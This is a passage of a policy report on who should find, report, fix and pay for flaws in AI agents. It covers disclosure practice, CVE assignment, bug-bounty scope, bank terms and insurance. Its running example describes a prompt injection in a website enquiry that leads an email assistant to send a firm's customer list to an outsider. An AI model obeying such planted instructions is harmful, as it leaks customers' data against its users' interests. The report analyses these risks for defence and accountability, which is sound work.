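| Who must act before sale | Makers of medical devices and, in California, of connected devices; nobody in general for an email assistant | Makers, importers and sellers of connected consumer devices | Providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion |
| Who must report | Developers of the largest models in California, if a theft of weights leads to death or injury; companies that lose certain personal data | Organisations whose data breaches put people at risk; essential services and some digital services after significant incidents | Makers of network hardware and software, within two days of learning of a flaw |
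| Who can sue | People with injuries or damaged property, often only if a safer design was available; Californians whose unencrypted personal data a thief takes | People whom defective goods injure; others if they can prove negligence or a breach of contract | People whom a defective product harms, if the software counts as a product |

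## Who must find, report and fix weaknesses: the model maker, the product builder or the customer?

Most of these laws hold one company responsible, usually the maker of the finished product. But several companies may have helped make an email assistant, and the one that first notices an attack may be unable to stop it.

### One flaw, four companies

Suppose a building firm buys an email assistant from a start-up. The start-up built it on a large developer's model, and it uses another supplier's connector to reach the firm's customer database, which also stores enquiries from the firm's website. Someone submits an enquiry containing an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's enquiries, the connector passes on the text, the model follows the instruction, and the assistant sends the list.

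| | What it can see | What it can change | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Similar attacks on other products | The model's training | Tell which addresses are outside the firm |
| Start-up | Each use of a tool | The assistant's permissions and approval steps | Retrain the model |
| Connector supplier | Which records the assistant requested | How many records it hands over, and whether it labels text from strangers | See what the assistant does with them |
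| Building firm | The enquiry, and later the complaints | Which data the assistant can reach | Inspect the model or the connector |

The building firm will probably find out first, perhaps when customers complain of strange phone calls, but it can see only that its own assistant sent an email. The start-up can see from its logs that the assistant read some enquiries, fetched the customer list and sent a message. To learn why, it needs the text the model received, which it may have deleted to protect the firm's privacy. The connector supplier has only a record of a permitted account requesting permitted data. The model's developer may recognise the wording of the attack from other products, but its contract may forbid its staff to read business customers' requests.

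Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between a model's provider, the provider of the system built on it and the organisation that uses that system. They doubt that a duty to pass information down the chain is enough. In this example, the start-up could have excellent documentation for the model and still not know that the connector returns text typed by strangers.

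The start-up can make the best repair, which is to have the assistant ask before it writes to a new address. This could take a day, but it would protect only the start-up's own customers. If the connector supplier labelled text from the enquiry form as untrusted, every product that uses the connector could benefit, as long as its maker acted on the label. The developer can train the model to resist such instructions, which would make the attack rarer across thousands of products but would not eliminate it. The building firm can switch off the connector immediately and go back to reading its enquiries itself.

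### Reporting a flaw that works one time in 20

Security researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the company privately, give it time to repair the flaw (often 90 days), and then publish the details. If several companies are involved, a body such as CERT/CC can pass the report on and help them agree on a publication date. Aim Labs and Microsoft followed this practice with EchoLeak, which they made public after the repair.

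The practice assumes the company can reproduce the flaw. If an injection works one time in 20, an engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work. She would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A useful report therefore has to include how many times the researcher tried the attack, how often it succeeded, and the exact system tested. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that "Claude" can mean several model families and versions, with or without extended thinking, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. Most of the reporting forms they examined ask only for the model's name or leave the details to a free-text box.

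The same injection may work on many companies' products. If a researcher tells only the start-up, the others stay exposed, and if she publishes once the start-up has fixed its product, attackers can try her method on the rest. Telling every company takes much longer because each has its own reporting form and rules. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness.

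It is also unclear when the waiting period should end. For a conventional flaw, the developer can release a repaired version, but after retraining a model, it may only be able to say that an attack now works 2% of the time instead of 20%. One workable compromise is to publish the route into the product and the limits that now block it, but withhold the exact wording of the attack. Customers then learn what to check, and attackers have to work out the wording themselves.

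### The proposal for shared reports

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed three changes to how people report flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use standard reports and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would accept reports of a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. A shared system would send each report to everyone it might concern. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) supports such a system and gives an example in which Meta subscribes to any report tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models.

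The promise of legal protection matters because testing somebody else's product can break its terms of service or even computer-crime law. A researcher who fears a lawsuit may keep quiet about a weakness, or publish it anonymously without warning the company.

The follow-up, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form that sends one report to many recipients. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. The designers also consulted 49 experts and found that reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted detail.

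The reporter must answer six questions on the new form and may see up to 30, depending on the flaw. Early questions cover whether the flaw has caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately. The reporter can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. In the building firm's case, a single report could go to the start-up, the connector supplier and the model's developer.

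The form solves the problem of finding the right address, but it can't make anyone act on a report. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form might also worsen a problem that software maintainers raised at a forum in July 2026, where they complained of duplicates, false alarms and long AI-written reports that hide the real finding (CVE Program, 2026). If sending a report to 30 recipients takes one click, careless reporters will do it too. Requiring evidence, such as the number of successful attempts, would help keep useful reports from getting lost.

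### Does a prompt injection get a CVE number?

In 2026, GitLab, which makes software for programming teams, found a prompt-injection flaw in its product and published an entry for it, CVE-2026-96893. In the entry, as listed by GCVE, GitLab tells customers to upgrade to version 19.2.8, 19.3.5, 19.4.2 or later. Customers can check which version they have to see whether they need to upgrade.

An entry for a model would be much harder to act on. In an article on its developer website, the chip company NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should generally go to the applications and frameworks that load a model, because the exploitable flaws are usually in the code around the model. In October 2025, a working group of the CVE programme presented draft guidance to the CVE Board (2025) on when a flaw in an AI product should get a number, and also stressed that most such problems arise in applications.

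The harm from prompt injection depends on the product that uses the model. MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, calls the consequences "entirely contextual" in its catalogue of general types of weakness. The same weakness might make one product print a racial slur and let an attacker run code on another. A CVE number for the model would cover both products, but neither owner could tell from it how serious the problem is.

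NVIDIA's rule works less well when the flaw is in the model. If someone plants a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, every product built on it has the same hidden behaviour, and separate CVE entries for a few of those products wouldn't warn users of the others. NVIDIA says "in most cases", which leaves room for an exception here. NVIDIA also publishes models, so it has an interest in where CVE numbers are assigned, although it makes frameworks too and would receive the CVE numbers for those.

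The number of CVE entries in MITRE's prompt-injection category is a poor measure of how common the attack is. MITRE's guidance, which Luxembourg's computer-incident centre CIRCL reproduces, allows indirect injection to be filed under a different category, and a company that considers an injection normal behaviour may never request a CVE number.

Even when a flaw has a number, customers may not know that it affects them. The building firm bought an email assistant and may never have heard of the connector inside it. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that incomplete product names and identifiers make it hard to match a flaw in a component to the products that contain it. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added that AI tools now find flaws in abandoned projects for which nobody is clearly responsible. The start-up is best placed to work out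 whether a component's flaw affects the assistant, because it knows which components it used.

CISA wants AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE programme, and they could gain the authority to issue CVE numbers themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Many software makers, including GitLab, already do this, and they know their products best. But issuing its own numbers also lets a company decide whether a flaw in its product counts as a vulnerability, so outside researchers need somewhere to appeal.

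### What companies pay for

Some companies pay researchers for reports through bug bounties. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies from August 2025. They found that 36% of the companies had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws.

Companies' policies agreed on familiar kinds of damage. All nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, but only three of 11 did so for jailbreaks and one of seven for hallucinations, in which a model states something false. These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because a company can verify that a researcher read somebody else's file, whereas a jailbreak may only give the researcher an answer he asked for.

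The table compares four large developers' rules in 2025. The rewards are the highest each company advertised for the programme concerned.

| Company | What it accepts | What it excludes or sends elsewhere | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Security flaws in its own systems, and "universal" jailbreaks that defeat its safeguards on many questions | Under the jailbreak bounty, tricks that work only on a narrow question | $25,000 for a universal jailbreak |
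| Google | Three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, and theft of its models | Jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session; forbidden content goes to another channel | $30,000 for AI flaws |
| Microsoft | AI flaws ranked on a published severity scale | Prompt injections that affect nobody but the attacker | $30,000 for Copilot |
| OpenAI | Security flaws in its products | Problems with a model's answers, which it says often "cannot be fixed directly" | $100,000 for exceptional security findings |

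Companies revise these rules often. Piao and colleagues counted 205 changes concerning AI between 2018 and August 2025, and Microsoft made the most. The maximum rewards are also a poor guide to what a typical report earns. Of 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 priced them the same as other flaws, nine generally paid more for them and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional one.

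Under rules like these, a researcher who gets an assistant to follow instructions in a stranger's email may earn nothing unless the assistant also leaks or changes something. This is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, since companies would otherwise have to pay for every new wording of an injection. But it gives researchers little reason to report an injection that is harmless now and could become dangerous when the company adds a tool.

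Nearly half of model providers mention AI flaws in their policies, but companies that make generative AI applications typically don't. If most of the flaws are in applications, as the CVE working group believes, many researchers will be reporting AI flaws to companies that haven't said whether they want such reports.

### A report that Anthropic declined

Piao and colleagues found that companies gave several reasons in their published rules for excluding AI flaws. Eight companies wanted more evidence of harm, seven regarded some attacks as the model's expected behaviour, and five excluded results that a researcher can't reproduce reliably.

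The April 2026 dispute between OX Security and Anthropic over MCP, Anthropic's standard for connectors, shows what "expected behaviour" can mean. Many MCP connectors run on the same computer as the assistant, which starts them by running a command from its settings. OX Security found products in which an outsider could influence that setting and replace the command with their own, which the computer would then run.

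OX Security wanted Anthropic to restrict these commands in the software kits it supplies to developers. It argued that one change to the kits would protect every product built with them, whereas if the job were left to each product's maker, some would never do it. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intentional and that developers must check what goes into the setting.

Anthropic is right that starting a program is the purpose of this feature. A developer who lets strangers choose the program has made an ordinary mistake, and a strict list of permitted commands would stop some legitimate connectors from working. But when many developers make the same mistake, the design is probably part of the cause. Better defaults helped reduce SQL injection, even though careful programmers could always have avoided it. Anthropic could similarly have blocked unfamiliar commands unless a developer deliberately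 allowed them. OX Security sells security products and gains from publicity, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

A company that declines a report should at least say who else it expects to deal with the problem. In the building firm's case, the connector supplier might say that returning the enquiry text is expected behaviour, because its product is supposed to return whatever is in the database. Someone would have to tell the start-up this before it could accept the answer and add its own limit.

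### Who bears the loss from a hijacked agent?

Contracts often assign the losses from an attack before anyone asks who could have prevented it. Under JPMorgan Chase's warning of 13 October 2026, customers bear the losses from their own agents, ActuIA reported. The bank is also trying to keep such agents out. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors the same day that outside agents were "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Customers can still share their data through approved services that don't need their passwords.

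Other banks followed. In November Citi told customers in its user agreement that they are responsible for what their agents do (PYMNTS, *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). The new terms treat everything the agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, according to a Korean news report (송, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, 2026). Bank of America has limited agents' access while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise.

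The banks argue that they see only a correct password and a valid payment order. They didn't choose the agent and can't see the web page or email that misled it. However, a JPMorgan spokesperson told Hong that the bank blocks third-party agents it detects trying to log in with customers' passwords, so it can stop some agents. The banks may also have a commercial motive. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, notes that American banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

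These terms may not always be enforceable. Under US federal rules, a consumer who reports an unauthorised electronic transfer within two business days of learning that someone has stolen the means of access loses at most $50, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it. A bank would say this exception applies when a customer gives an agent her password. The customer would answer that she gave the password to the agent, not to the criminal who hijacked it. If a criminal steals $5,000 this way, the customer could lose $50 or $5,000, depending on which reading a court accepts.

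She could also turn to the agent's maker, whose terms probably limit what it owes her. Businesses face the same problem. If the leaked customer list costs the building firm $200,000 and the start-up's contract limits its liability to a year's fees of $6,000, the firm bears the other $194,000. The start-up can try to recover its $6,000 from the model's developer, but the developer's contract probably limits liability too. A large bank that buys an assistant for 50,000 employees can negotiate better terms, but a building firm with 12 employees usually can't.

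### Why insurers may exclude the model

The firm's insurance may not cover the rest. Trout and colleagues report that most insurance for AI agents is "silent", meaning that existing policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes don't mention AI, so the insurer may have to pay for losses it didn't include in its prices. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI for this reason, so the firm could lose coverage for the assistant when it renews its policy.

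Insurers worry most about losses that happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 to a hijacked assistant in a year. If the attacks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims totaling $1 million, and more than 20 claims are very unlikely. If all the firms use the same model and a single flaw affects either all of them or none, the average loss is still $1 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $100 million in one year, which might bankrupt it.

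Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, risks such as the failure of an upstream model provider. This is prudent for the insurer but leaves the start-up and its customers without cover for the part of the product they can least control. It could also lead to disputes over what caused a loss. In the building firm's case, the insurer might blame the model for following the text, while the firm might blame the start-up for letting the assistant write to strangers.

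The same experts think insurers could offer much larger cover by 2030 if they tested agents themselves and shared data on incidents. An insurer that charged less for an assistant with strict sending limits would give the start-up a reason to add those limits. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents, so he has an interest in this market growing. Still, an insurer that has to pay when an assistant is hijacked has more reason to test it honestly than a vendor does.

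### Where should responsibility lie?

The main argument for making the model's developer responsible for weaknesses is that a few developers supply the models for most products, so one improvement in training can protect thousands of them. The developer also sees attacks on many products and usually has more money and expertise than the companies that use its model. If it never had to pay for a hijacking, it would have less reason to make its next model more resistant.

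But the developer doesn't decide what a product can do. Its model might write bedtime stories in one product and pay invoices in another. If the developer had to pay for every loss, it might forbid the riskier uses or raise prices for all its customers, including the publisher of bedtime stories.

The company that builds the product chooses its tools, permissions and connectors, and can limit the damage even when the model fails. NVIDIA's argument about CVE numbers also supports holding that company responsible, and EU law places responsibility first on the manufacturer of the finished product. But a small start-up may not know enough to choose well. It can't inspect the model's training data, and the model's developer may replace the model with a new version that responds differently to the same email.

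The customer knows which data is sensitive and can decide whether the assistant needs access to it. A firm that gives a meeting-scheduling assistant access to its payroll has taken a risk that nobody else could have prevented. Making customers pay also discourages them from sharing passwords carelessly. But most customers can't test an assistant against hidden instructions, and they may not know that a connector or a new tool has changed the risk. Yet under Citi's reported terms, the customer pays even if she did everything the agent's maker advised.

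Economists often favour placing a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. In the building firm's case, that is the start-up, which could have added one approval step. The loss would instead fall on the developer if it had known for months that a new version of its model obeyed such text far more often and hadn't told the start-up. It would fall on the firm if the start-up had provided the approval step and the firm had turned it off after a clear warning. A fair rule would therefore make the product builder responsible by default, and let it pass on the loss only if it could show that another party withheld information or removed a safeguard. The builder would then have a reason to keep good logs and demand better information from its suppliers, because without them it would have to pay.
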